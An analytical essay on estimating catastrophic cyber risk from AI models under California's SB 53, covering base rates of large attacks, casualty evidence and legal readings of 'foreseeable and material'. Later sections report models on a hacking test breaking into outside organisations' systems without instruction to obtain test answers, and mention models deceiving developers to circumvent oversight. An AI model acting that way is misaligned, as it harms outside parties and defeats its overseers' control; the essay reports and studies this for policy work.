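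An assessor can avoid much of this problem by reporting two figures, one compared with a world without AI models and one compared with the models attackers can get. If only the second is small, the reader can see that the conclusion depends on what other companies have done. The conclusion could also change quickly, for example if a rival withdrew its model or tightened its safeguards.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

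Readers have good reason to be sceptical of these estimates. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work for a developer, describe putting figures on the cost of each stage as "subjective and context-dependent". Murray and colleagues have not yet checked their models against real incidents, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their nine experts did not always answer consistently. One gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, and another gave the same answer for the easiest and hardest tasks. Ideally, estimates further from the group's would have had wider ranges, but for some experts there was almost no such relationship.

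Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that measuring a model's abilities is not enough, because the risk also depends on whether attackers would adopt it and how much harm they could do. Applying this to language models as hacking assistants, they found that the models usually complied with requests but were only moderately accurate. They judged the risk moderate because the models gave attackers limited advantages. That judgment dates from early 2025 and does not carry over to a model that can take over a browser by itself. The general argument against relying on test scores alone still holds, and it supports building a risk model.

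A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argued that it would be better to show cybersecurity experts the new AI model and ask them directly how much damage they expect. The commenter said that multiplying many small estimates leaves out effects that could change the answer completely. Criminals might attack far more often once they found it profitable, defenders might spend far more after heavy losses, and governments might step in. SaferAI's researchers conceded that their risk models are static and treat the factors as independent, and said this was probably their biggest drawback. But they had found that experts reason more easily about narrow questions, and that people who answer a broad one may be imagining quite different attacks. A detailed model also lets people see which factor is driving the result.

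Halstead and Righetti's study provides some evidence on this dispute because it used both methods. The direct and detailed estimates both pointed to a several-fold increase in risk. But when respondents directly estimated the total yearly damage from worms without any improvement in AI, their answers were about ten times what past attacks would suggest, which Halstead and Righetti found implausible. So direct estimates are no more reliable, at least with a small group. The detailed estimates were also imprecise. Within each group, the 90% ranges spanned a factor of 10 to 100, although the groups' medians were usually within a factor of ten of each other.

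Halstead and Righetti argue that giving a number is no less honest than withholding one, because the alternative is a judgement based on intuition, which is also open to bias. A statement that the risk is "low" still depends on guesses about how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, but the reader can't see those guesses. Two assessors might both write "low" when one means one in 100 and the other means one in 100,000.

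SaferAI's researchers cite nuclear power as a precedent for this kind of modelling. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic study of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures that regulators worried about, and such faults led to the Three Mile Island accident that year. The analogy is limited because attackers, unlike reactors, change their methods when defences improve. This is a reason to give wide ranges for risk estimates and update them often.

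A risk model can also show an assessor when more testing would not help. Some of the largest disagreements among Halstead and Righetti's respondents were about how capable mid-level attackers are and whether states would be willing to release a worm. Another hacking benchmark would not settle the question about states. If the finding depends on that question, the assessor needs evidence about the attackers, and a higher or lower test score should not change the conclusion much.

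## Estimating how often cyberattacks reach the legal thresholds

A risk model's estimate is easier to trust if it roughly fits the record of past attacks. The base rate of very large cyberattacks, meaning how often they have happened so far, also gives assessors a starting estimate of the risk without the new AI model, which they need to calculate the added risk. But the record is short, and people can reasonably dispute almost every figure in it.

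### Attacks that cost more than $1 billion

At least five attacks since 2017 have credible loss estimates above $1 billion. The estimates come from a White House assessment, the FBI, a victim's own accounts, Cyence (a firm that models cyber risk for insurers), and the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that grades cyber events by their cost.

| Attack | Estimated loss | Who estimated it | What the figure covers |
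|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry worm, May 2017 | $4–8 billion | Cyence | Interrupted business and repairs worldwide |
| NotPetya worm, June 2017 | $10 billion | White House | Total damage worldwide |
| Change Healthcare, a US processor of medical claims, February 2024 | About $3 billion | UnitedHealth, its owner | The owner's response costs and lost business in 2024 |
| Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, February 2025 | $1.5 billion | FBI | Cryptocurrency stolen |
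| Jaguar Land Rover, August 2025 | £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) | Cyber Monitoring Centre | UK losses only, mostly lost output |

The $10 billion estimate for NotPetya is the most quoted of these figures and one of the roughest. Greenberg (2018), in *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, an article for *Wired*, confirmed it with Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser. The six company losses that Greenberg listed, from $870 million at the drug maker Merck down to $129 million at Reckitt Benckiser, add up to only about $2.3 billion, so the rest would have to come from many other victims. A few weeks after the attack, Cyence put the cost at $850 million, which would have left NotPetya below the legal threshold. That estimate was too low, since the six companies alone lost more, but an assessor working in July 2017 could easily have relied on it.

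The estimate for Jaguar Land Rover has a published method, so it is easier to check. The Cyber Monitoring Centre gives a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, modelled from public accounts, industry benchmarks and conversations with people affected. The carmaker's main UK plants stopped for about five weeks, at a modelled loss of £108 million a week, or about £540 million in total. Most of the remainder comes from the slow return to full production and suppliers' losses, with a smaller amount for rebuilding computer systems. The estimate leaves out the company's overseas operations.

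Nearly all of that is lost profit and fixed costs, which may not count as property loss under SB 53. If they don't, Jaguar Land Rover drops off the list, and Change Healthcare probably does too. Bybit fits the wording best, because it lost $1.5 billion of property in one theft. NotPetya probably also fits because it wiped computers around the world, but nobody seems to have separated the cost of the ruined machines and data from the cost of idle factories and ports.

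Some larger claims don't belong on the list. After criminals exploited the MOVEit file-transfer program in 2023, analysts estimated losses of roughly $10 billion or more by multiplying the number of people whose records leaked by an average cost per record. Nobody had observed losses on that scale. Attackers' own claims are even weaker evidence. When hackers breached Canvas, an education platform, in April 2026, they claimed to have data on 275 million people, but public filings confirmed about 18,400, according to *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026).

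No attack so far in 2026 seems to have a credible estimate above $1 billion. *Grocery Giant Ahold Delhaize Estimates Financial Toll of October Cyberattack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the Dutch-Belgian supermarket group expects the attack to cut its sales by €200–250 million. Lost sales overstate the loss, because a shop that sells fewer groceries also buys fewer. *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (CBS News, 2026) gives a larger figure from the same autumn, $6 billion, for the cost of technology outages to the US economy, but officials attributed most of those outages to technical faults, not attacks.

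Whoever compiles such a list also decides where one incident ends and the next begins. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* describes how the Cyber Monitoring Centre treated the 2025 attacks on two British retailers, Marks & Spencer and Co-op, as a single event costing £270–440 million, but left out an attack on Harrods from the same weeks. The Marks & Spencer and Co-op losses are below $1 billion whether they are counted together or separately. Had the victims been slightly bigger, the grouping alone could have determined whether the losses met the legal threshold for a catastrophe.

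### From a handful of incidents to a yearly rate

If large attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−λ). The rate λ is the number of incidents divided by the number of years. Both numbers depend on the assessor's choices, as the table shows (it treats 2026 as a complete year).

| Incidents counted | Number | Years | Rate per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
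|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those since 2024 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 63% |
| All five, counting from 2017 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 39% |
| All five, counting from 2010 | 5 | 17 | 0.29 | 25% |
| Clearest property losses only (NotPetya and Bybit), counting from 2010 | 2 | 17 | 0.12 | 11% |

A defensible base rate for the money threshold is therefore about 10% to about 60% a year. Starting the count in 2017, when the list begins, biases the rate upward because two of the five attacks happened that year. Starting in 2010 is also arbitrary, but that date doesn't depend on when the listed attacks happened.

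The estimates in these rows are also uncertain because they rest on few incidents. Five incidents in 17 years are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of 0.1 to 0.7 a year. For an assessor who must pick one figure, a 25% chance of at least one incident a year seems a reasonable starting point if lost business counts as property loss, and 11% if it does not.

Three of the five attacks fall in the last three years, which is some evidence that the rate is rising. If the five had fallen at random across the 17 years, three or more would land in the final three years only about 4% of the time. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the three-year period was chosen after seeing the list. Broader measures are mixed. Stevenson found that the US cybersecurity agency added 246 flaws to its catalogue of those known to be exploited by attackers in the first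 nine months of 2026, one more than in all of 2025. But a count of data breaches for the first half of 2026 was about 10% lower than a year earlier. The specialists Stevenson consulted said that incomplete records made a definitive total impossible.

The forecasts that Halstead and Righetti collected offer a rough cross-check. Without the hypothetical AI model in their survey, the median expert's answers imply about a 12% chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage during 2026, and the median superforecaster's imply 5%. Only one worm, NotPetya, has caused that much damage in 17 years, a rate of about 6% a year. For this type of attack, at least, the superforecasters' estimate is close to the historical rate.

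No AI model conducted any of the five attacks by itself. The base rate therefore measures how often human hackers cause harm of this size, and it matters to a legal finding only as the baseline to which a model might add. The choice of incidents still affects how much risk a model would add. If a model made billion-dollar attacks 10% more frequent, the yearly chance of such an attack would rise by about two percentage points from the 25% base rate, and by about one point from the 11% base rate.

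Government hackers were behind three of the five attacks. The United States attributed WannaCry and the Bybit theft to North Korea and NotPetya to Russian military intelligence. A capability level that measures help to novices would not have applied to those three attacks, which is some reason to want evidence of how much a model helps skilled attackers.

### Why an average loss says little about a catastrophe

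An assessor with little data on disasters may turn to the much better data on ordinary attacks, but those figures vary enormously. The insurer Hiscox put the average cost of an incident at $52,000 (Coker, 2026, *Cyber-Attacks Cost Organizations $52,000 on Average*), while IBM (2026) put the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, nearly a hundred times as much. Both can be right because they sampled different victims and counted different costs, but neither helps much in estimating how often attacks reach the legal thresholds.

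Cyber losses are heavy-tailed, which means that a few events cause most of the total damage. If 9,999 attacks cost $52,000 each and one costs $10 billion, the average is about $1.05 million, and the single large attack accounts for 95% of the damage. If all 10,000 attacks cost $1.05 million each, the average would be the same, but none would come near the threshold. The average alone therefore can't show whether any attack reached the threshold.

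A small share of cyber insurance claims are much larger than the typical claim. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims*, reported on a study of 69,683 claims for incidents between 2019 and 2025. Half of the claims by large companies exceeded about $283,000, and the top 2.5% exceeded $22 million, almost 80 times as much.

How likely is a large company's claim to reach $1 billion? One common way to extend the data is a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the loss follows the familiar bell shape. A lognormal curve through those two points puts about one claim in 8,500 above $1 billion. Another common choice is a power law. If the chance of exceeding a loss halves every time the loss doubles, starting from 2.5% at $22 million, then

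P(loss > $1 billion) = 2.5% × (22 ÷ 1,000) = 0.055%

or about one claim in 1,800. Both curves agree with the published figures, and they differ by a factor of nearly five at the only place the law cares about. If the tail were somewhat fatter, the gap would be wider. Claims data can't settle which curve is right, because there are too few billion-dollar claims to compare with either.

Insurance records may also miss the largest losses, since policies have limits and many costs fall on people other than the policyholder. The risk-modelling firm Cyberwrite compared 26 large incidents with the claims figures and found losses up to 140 times the top benchmark. If that benchmark is $22 million, the largest loss was about $3 billion. Cyberwrite sells loss estimates to insurers and argues that companies are underinsured, so it has an interest in finding a large gap, though the direction of its finding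 is unsurprising.

Heavy tails also make it hard to interpret figures on AI's effect. IBM found that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled, and that these cost $6 million on average, about $1 million more than the overall average. AI may make ordinary breaches somewhat more expensive, or attackers who use AI may pick richer victims. In either case, an assessor can't infer from these figures whether AI has made a $1 billion attack more likely, and IBM has traditionally excluded the very largest breaches from its main average.

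### Deaths and serious injuries

No cyberattack is known to have killed or seriously injured more than 50 identifiable people. The nearest evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023), which compared patients at US hospitals hit by ransomware with patients at hospitals that were not. It used records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. About three in 100 of these patients normally die in hospital, compared with about four in 100 of those already in a hospital when an attack began. The paper estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

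The legal figure falls within the range of that total, but the total covers many attacks over six years, while the law applies to each incident separately. The total is also a statistical estimate of how many more patients died than expected, and it does not identify which of them died because of an attack.

When investigators have looked for particular victims of a single cyberattack, they have found very few. After a 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals, one hospital trust confirmed that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death, and reports described at least two more patients with severe harm. In Germany in 2020, an ambulance had to take a dying woman to a more distant city because hackers had disabled the university hospital in Düsseldorf. Prosecutors opened a homicide inquiry but decided not to blame the hackers for her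 death, because she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway. Deaths like hers are the hardest to attribute to a hospital attack, because the patients most at risk are already seriously ill.

Still, the gap may be smaller than the list of confirmed victims suggests. At one extra death per 100 patients, an attack would need to affect about 5,100 inpatients to cause 51 extra deaths, far more than a single hospital has. But in May 2024 ransomware disrupted Ascension, a chain of about 140 US hospitals, which plausibly has several thousand older inpatients on any given day. If they fared as badly as the average patient in the study, that one incident may have come close to the casualty threshold or passed it, without anyone being able to identify the victims. I would not rest a finding on this estimate, and the effect might well be milder in a large chain that can move patients around.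 But it does show that "no precedent" means only that nobody has been able to attribute that many deaths to an attack.

Attacks on machinery are the other obvious way to cause mass casualties. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant reached its emergency shutdown controllers, but the equipment halted instead of failing dangerously. In October 2026, an attack forced French supermarkets to shut down their refrigerators, and Paris prosecutors indicated that it had caused fires, according to Digital Journal's *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* (2026). The attack hit roughly 250 to 300 shops in two chains.

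With no events in 17 years, the usual 95% upper limit on the annual rate is about three divided by the number of years. That gives a limit of 0.18 events a year, or a 16% chance of at least one in any given year. The true rate could be far lower, but the record alone is not enough to tell how much lower.

Government planners have tried to estimate the likelihood of such attacks using judgment. In July 2026, the UK government added scenarios for cyberattacks on water companies, data centres and the police to its National Risk Register, a public version of a classified assessment. *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that each scenario has a 5–25% likelihood and an impact band of up to 200 deaths, 400 casualties and hundreds of millions of pounds. Earlier editions assessed malicious risks over two years. If this one does too, the likelihood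 is roughly 2.5–13% a year.

These scenarios could meet California's casualty threshold while missing its money threshold. But "up to 200" deaths is the top of a band, not a forecast, and the register's casualties include harm to mental health, which may not legally count as "serious injury". The bands also change between editions. An earlier register included an infrastructure attack with up to 1,000 deaths and a cost in the billions, according to Telecoms Tech News.

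### Attacks that used AI

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, AI did most of the tactical work. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number. The known harm was stolen information. Nobody reported a death or injury, and no published loss is close to $1 billion, although stolen trade secrets might count as lost property and are hard to value.

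The date of Anthropic's account matters as much to foreseeability as the damage the campaign caused. Anthropic published it weeks before SB 53 took effect, so every developer that has assessed catastrophic risk under the law did so knowing that a model could carry out most of the work of a real intrusion. People still chose the targets, so the campaign is weaker evidence about unsupervised attacks.

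The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is stronger evidence on that point, because no person chose the target. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that models taking a hacking test searched other organisations' systems for the answers. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Fortune (2026) reported that the models also broke into four accounts on four other services, and that OpenAI had found nothing else as severe. OpenAI's customer data and services were unaffected.

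The incident fell far short of both legal thresholds. There were no reported injuries, and even a hypothetical clean-up bill of $10 million would be 1% of the $1 billion threshold. But the models stopped short of serious damage largely because they were trying to get test answers. They had gained control of servers at a company from which many others download software and data, and an intruder trying to cause destruction could have done far more with the same access.

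OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable. A developer would now struggle to argue that an uninstructed attack on outsiders is unforeseeable. An OpenAI team had already noticed a model with forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who responded to a related outage in July did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI detected the activity on July 19, more than a week after it had reached Hugging Face.

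To measure how often a model would do this, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the same evaluation, with tempting targets outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The test put models under unusual pressure and was designed to provoke the behaviour, so these rates can't be multiplied by the number of ChatGPT users to estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. OpenAI also believes, from retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incident. If so, the incident is most relevant to the risk from a developer's own internal use.

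The official warnings of autumn 2026 concern people who attack with AI. On November 3, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, though experts had not yet seen exploitation grow to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). One AI hacking tool, Artex, was reportedly behind a compromise of the European Commission.

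The FBI issued its own warning on December 5. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that campaigns since at least October had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The FBI did not name the agencies attacked or announce any arrests. Neither agency described an incident with mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, so on the public evidence all of these attacks fell well short of the thresholds.

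AI-assisted attacks are common, and governments expect more of them. Whether this makes a catastrophe more foreseeable depends on which kinds of attacks AI adds. If AI doubled the number of attacks of every size, the 25% base rate would rise to about 44%. If it added only small attacks on badly defended victims, the base rate would barely change.

The NCSC's observations in November suggest that attacks are likely to be small. It found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, that their tools were easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. In its annual review, however, it judged AI-powered malware "highly likely" to feature in ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028 (Poireault, 2026, *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*). A single attack is most likely to reach either threshold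 if it hits power, water or hospitals, and this forecast is already available to developers assessing models today.

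## Deciding whether the risk is foreseeable and material

Suppose an assessor concludes from the earlier steps that a particular model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of carrying out, without supervision, an attack that costs more than $1 billion. That estimate is not yet a legal finding, because SB 53 covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk. The law defines "deploy", "property" and "model weight", but not "foreseeable" or "material". New York's nearly identical definition raises the same problem.

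The act contains two hints about how to read "foreseeable and material". AGORA's copy includes an instruction to interpret the act liberally in line with its purposes, which favours the broader reading in a doubtful case. The legislature also found that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". "Due care" is a term from negligence law, which decides when people must pay for harm caused by their carelessness. An explainer from Brookings, a Washington research institute, goes further, describing the catastrophic risk standard as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. That seems too strong, because the binding sections require developers to publish, report and follow their own frameworks, not to keep the risk below any particular level.

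Still, negligence law is a sensible place to look for the meaning of "foreseeable", and courts have defined "material" in other fields of law. Courts developed these meanings for other kinds of dispute, so they are only analogies and do not bind a judge interpreting SB 53.

### Foreseeable: the type of harm, not its exact course

California courts can find an accident foreseeable even when its probability was low. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car left a busy street and hit a man in a phone booth. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could find the accident foreseeable even though nobody could have predicted that particular crash. The harm had to be likely enough that a thoughtful person would take it into account, but it did not have to be more likely than not.

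By analogy, a developer has to foresee the type of harm, but not which company its model would attack or which software flaw it would use. Whether the harm is foreseeable therefore depends heavily on how broadly an assessor describes the type. If the type is "a model breaks into an outside company without instructions", it has already happened, at Hugging Face. If it is "a model acting alone causes a loss of more than $1 billion", there is no known case, although human hackers have caused such losses several times. If it is "a cyberattack seriously injures more than 50 people", there is no confirmed case, whether by a model or by people.

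A description of the risk that omits the size of the harm is too broad for SB 53, because the definition includes it. But requiring a precedent that matches every element would be too strict, since the first such disaster would then always be unforeseeable. A reasonable middle course is to ask whether known events could combine to produce the harm. Models have broken into real companies unsupervised, and human attackers have turned similar break-ins into billion-dollar losses. A thoughtful developer would consider that the two could combine. Foreseeability is harder to argue for the casualty threshold, because there is no confirmed case of a break-in causing casualties on that scale, and an assessor would have to rely on near misses such as the intrusion at the Saudi petrochemical plant.

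The date of the finding also matters. Ziosi notes that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed had become documented concerns a year later. A developer's unpublished test results presumably also count towards what it could foresee.

On this reading, a risk with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring each year is easily foreseeable, and so are much rarer events. The foreseeability requirement protects a developer from being judged in hindsight when a model causes harm in a way that nobody with the knowledge of the time would have imagined. It will rarely rule out a risk that an assessor has already modeled, so most disputes will be about whether the risk is material.

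### Four readings of "material"

| Reading | Source of the idea | One-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $1 billion incident |
|---|---|---|
| More than trivial | Ordinary usage | Material |
| Enough to matter to a reasonable person's decision | Medical consent | Probably material |
| Probability weighed against magnitude | US securities law | Probably material, but it depends on the comparison |
| A substantial likelihood that the harm will happen | The words "will materially contribute" | Not material |

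The securities-law reading of "material" is the most developed. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that publicly and falsely denied merger talks, the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and magnitude, given the company's activity as a whole. The underlying test is whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important.

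The one-in-a-thousand risk has an expected loss of $1 million a year. That is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large" under SB 53, and a shareholder might well ignore it. But the legislature wrote SB 53 to protect the public, so the better test is what a state official or a resident would want to know. The expected loss is also higher if we count losses above the $1 billion minimum. If those losses follow the power law from the insurance example, with a cap of $100 billion, the average loss would be about $4.7 billion and the expected loss about $4.7 million a year.

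The Supreme Court did not simply multiply probability by magnitude either. It quoted an earlier ruling that a buyout is the most important event in a small company's life, so buyout talks can become material while they are still likely to fail. A catastrophe seems to deserve similar treatment. As a rough comparison, US nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year, even though such damage need not hurt anyone outside the plant. A risk of one in a thousand is ten times that target.

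Medical law also uses the phrase "material risk." In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable patient would be likely to find it significant in deciding on treatment. The risk in that case was about a 1% chance of paralysis. The comparison with SB 53 is loose, because the patient bears the whole danger and can refuse the operation, while Californians have no such choice about a model. But the case suggests that "material" has no fixed percentage and that a small chance of grave injury can qualify.

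The case for reading "material" as "more than trivial" rests on the structure of the definition. The legislature addressed magnitude separately, with thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, so "material" may only need to screen out negligible probabilities. This reading is supported by the whistleblower provisions, which protect an employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The word "substantial" would be redundant if every catastrophic risk were already a substantial danger, so a material risk can presumably be less than substantial.

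With a lower probability threshold, almost every frontier model might pose a catastrophic risk, and the label would tell readers little. The Supreme Court had a similar worry that companies would overwhelm shareholders with trivial information. That worry has less force here because a large developer must publish summaries of its assessments and their results whatever it concludes. A lower threshold would change the content of the summaries more than their number, and it would not block any releases. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), argues that lawmakers should begin with disclosure duties because detailed rules could not keep up with the technology. If a finding only leads to disclosure, there is less reason to require a high probability first.

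A catastrophic risk is a risk that the developer's activity "will materially contribute" to the harm. The word "will" describes the event, not how probable it is, since a "risk that it will rain" can be small. It therefore does not support the strictest reading, which requires a real likelihood.

Practitioners often replace "will" with "could" when they summarise the law. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, keeps "will materially contribute", but another firm, Goodwin (2025), writes that the activity "could cause" the harm, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also uses "could". Anthropic's letter supporting the bill, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, described catastrophic risks as those that "could foreseeably and materially contribute" to a disaster. A capability level comes close to measuring whether a model could cause a disaster,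 but deciding whether there is a material risk that it will requires a forecast. An assessor who works from a summary that uses "could" may therefore answer an easier question than the one in the statute.

Whichever reading applies, the figure tested for materiality has to reflect marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society is used to from earlier technology such as search engines. The committee explained that the definition follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the governor, which advised concentrating on marginal risk. If there is a 0.5% yearly chance that a model carries out a billion-dollar attack, but in four cases out of five the attackers would have done the same damage with older tools, the figure to test is closer to 0.1%. The committee compared AI models with search engines, not with rival AI models, which fits the statute's exclusion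 for public information.

### The direct argument from a level to a finding

Some readers will want to skip the probabilities and reason from the level itself. Their argument has a natural appeal, because it uses the developer's own words:

1. The developer defined the level by the severe harm that a model at that level could enable.
2. The model has reached the level.
3. The harm is therefore foreseeable, at least to the developer.
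4. Severe harm is larger than the harm in the statute.
5. The risk is therefore material.

The first premise holds in a weaker form, which is that a model at OpenAI's Critical level could make severe harm more likely, though OpenAI does not say how much more likely. A developer can object that its levels describe abilities, not harms, and OpenAI's definition of Critical does mention zero-days and hardened targets but no casualties. However, OpenAI writes in its governance framework that its risk tiers describe things a model might do that "could meaningfully increase risk of severe harm". It also tracks an area of risk only if it can identify a causal route from the capability to such harm.

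The evidence for the second premise is strong when a developer states that a model meets the threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra in September, and much weaker when the rating is precautionary.

A harm that a developer took into account in its practical decisions meets the foreseeability standard from the phone booth case almost by definition. Critics can object that companies imagine far-fetched disasters when they write safety policies, and that it seems unfair to hold a developer responsible for foreseeing everything on its list, especially if a less careful rival wrote no list. But a company doesn't usually design safeguards, pay for them and delay products over a scenario it considers fanciful. The rival also gains little from writing no list, since foreseeability depends on what a reasonable developer would have considered. The argument does have one gap, because the harm the developer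 had in mind may involve human hackers directing the model, and foreseeing that is different from foreseeing an unsupervised attack.

Thousands of casualties exceed SB 53's threshold of 50, but the fourth premise still fails if the severe harm is a total across many attacks or consists of losses that SB 53 does not count. The premise is therefore more likely to hold for Critical, which OpenAI links to catastrophe from a single actor, than for High, where the main concern is the volume of attacks.

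The last step, from severe harm to material risk, is the weakest, because severity is a matter of magnitude and a material risk also needs some probability. A developer could assign the same capability level to a model with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of contributing to a disaster and to one with a one-in-a-million yearly chance.

Under the securities reading, an enormous magnitude can make up for a tiny probability, but this supports the argument only up to a point. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $200 billion attack has an expected cost of $20 million a year, twenty times as much as the example at the start. At one in a million, the expected cost is $200,000 a year, which few people would call material. Expensive safeguards don't prove that a developer sees more than a negligible risk, because companies adopt them for other reasons too, such as their reputation, pressure from governments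 or the wish to practise before a more dangerous model arrives.

Together with recent incidents, the argument can usually establish that the risk is foreseeable, but it can't establish that the risk is material. In practice, it helps locate the disagreement. If a model has reached the Critical level and its developer denies that the risk is material, the developer should be able to name the step in its risk model that makes a disaster improbable.

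### What the legislature took out of the bill

The drafting history of SB 53 is another reason not to infer a legal finding directly from a capability level. An earlier draft separately defined "dangerous capability", and that definition was much closer to the developers' levels than anything in the final law. The table compares the bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2025, including amendments the bill's author had accepted, with the law the governor signed that September.

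| Point | Bill in July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Role of capability | The harm had to involve a "dangerous capability", meaning a model's capacity to do one of four things | The harm has to involve a model doing one of three things |
| Cyberattacks | "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack" | A cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Attacks that count together | "A single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A single incident |
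| A model reaches a developer's threshold for the first time | The developer has to report it to the Attorney General | No report for that reason alone |

The July amendments would have required a developer to set thresholds for both dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risk, and to disclose when a model reached either. Legislators therefore knew the difference between the two. In September they removed the separate definition of dangerous capabilities. The committee's second analysis describes this as "collapsing" it into catastrophic risk, and lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. This suggests that a capability alone has no legal consequence under the final text unless the developer's own framework gives it one.

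The legislature may instead have folded dangerous capability into catastrophic risk because it saw a capability as part of what makes a risk catastrophic. The committee's September analysis gives this reading some support, because it still describes each item on the list as "a capability" that once required expert knowledge. The section on thresholds also still mentions capabilities. But this shows only that a capability is one element. Even in July, the bill also required a foreseeable and material risk, so no version that the committee analysed treated a dangerous capability as sufficient.

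The change to the cyber wording is clearer evidence. The earlier wording, "conduct or assist", would have covered a model that helped a human hacker. The legislature dropped "assist" and added the requirement about supervision, so it is hard to argue that the cyber provision still covers ordinary misuse by human attackers. Dropping "scheme, or course of conduct" similarly weakens the case for adding up the losses from a long criminal campaign.

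California courts consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, but this history should not carry too much weight. The amendments appeared late, in early September. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the September 11 hearing, records the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, limiting each side to two witnesses with two minutes each. The committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. There is little sign that anyone debated what "foreseeable" and "material" meant, and both words had been in the bill since at least July.

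### Before or after safeguards

The one-in-a-thousand figure might be the risk with the developer's safeguards working, while the same model without them might have a 2% yearly chance of causing the harm. On almost any reading, 2% is material. The developer will want to use the lower figure and a critic will want to use the higher one. Both can find support in the statute.

The case for measuring the risk before safeguards starts with the framework provisions:

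- Developers must set thresholds for models with "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", which ties the risk to what the model can do.
- They must then apply mitigations based on the results of that assessment, so the assessment comes first.
- The statute defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". If a risk became catastrophic only after mitigation, there would be nothing for the framework to mitigate.
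- The ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk and the "management of catastrophic risk" separately, as though the risk exists whether or not the developer manages it well.

The case for measuring the risk with safeguards in place starts with the definition. The risk has to come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, and releasing a model with filters and monitoring is a different activity from releasing it without them. "Will materially contribute" also points to what will happen in the real world, where the safeguards exist.

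Two other provisions make little sense if safeguards don't count. One covers reportable incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Defeating the controls could hardly increase the risk if they had no bearing on it, and "increased" would be an odd word if the deception only revealed how dangerous the model already was. The other requires developers to assess the risk from internal use, including from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which assumes that those mechanisms exist.

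One of the act's findings appears to support both sides. It expresses concern that advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks "unless they are developed with careful diligence and reasonable precaution". On this wording, the risk comes from a system's capabilities, but precaution can affect whether those capabilities pose it.

The most coherent reading is probably that the legislature used "catastrophic risk" at two stages. At the screening stage, it wrote of capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk and of the "potential" for one, so the assessor should ignore safeguards. The definition itself concerns the developer's actual conduct, so a final finding about a release should count the safeguards that come with it. OpenAI's governance framework fits this reading, since it sets tiers by capability and then judges whether the residual risk is acceptable.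 But the statute does not use the word "acceptable". A one-in-a-thousand risk may be material even if a company decides that the benefits justify taking it.

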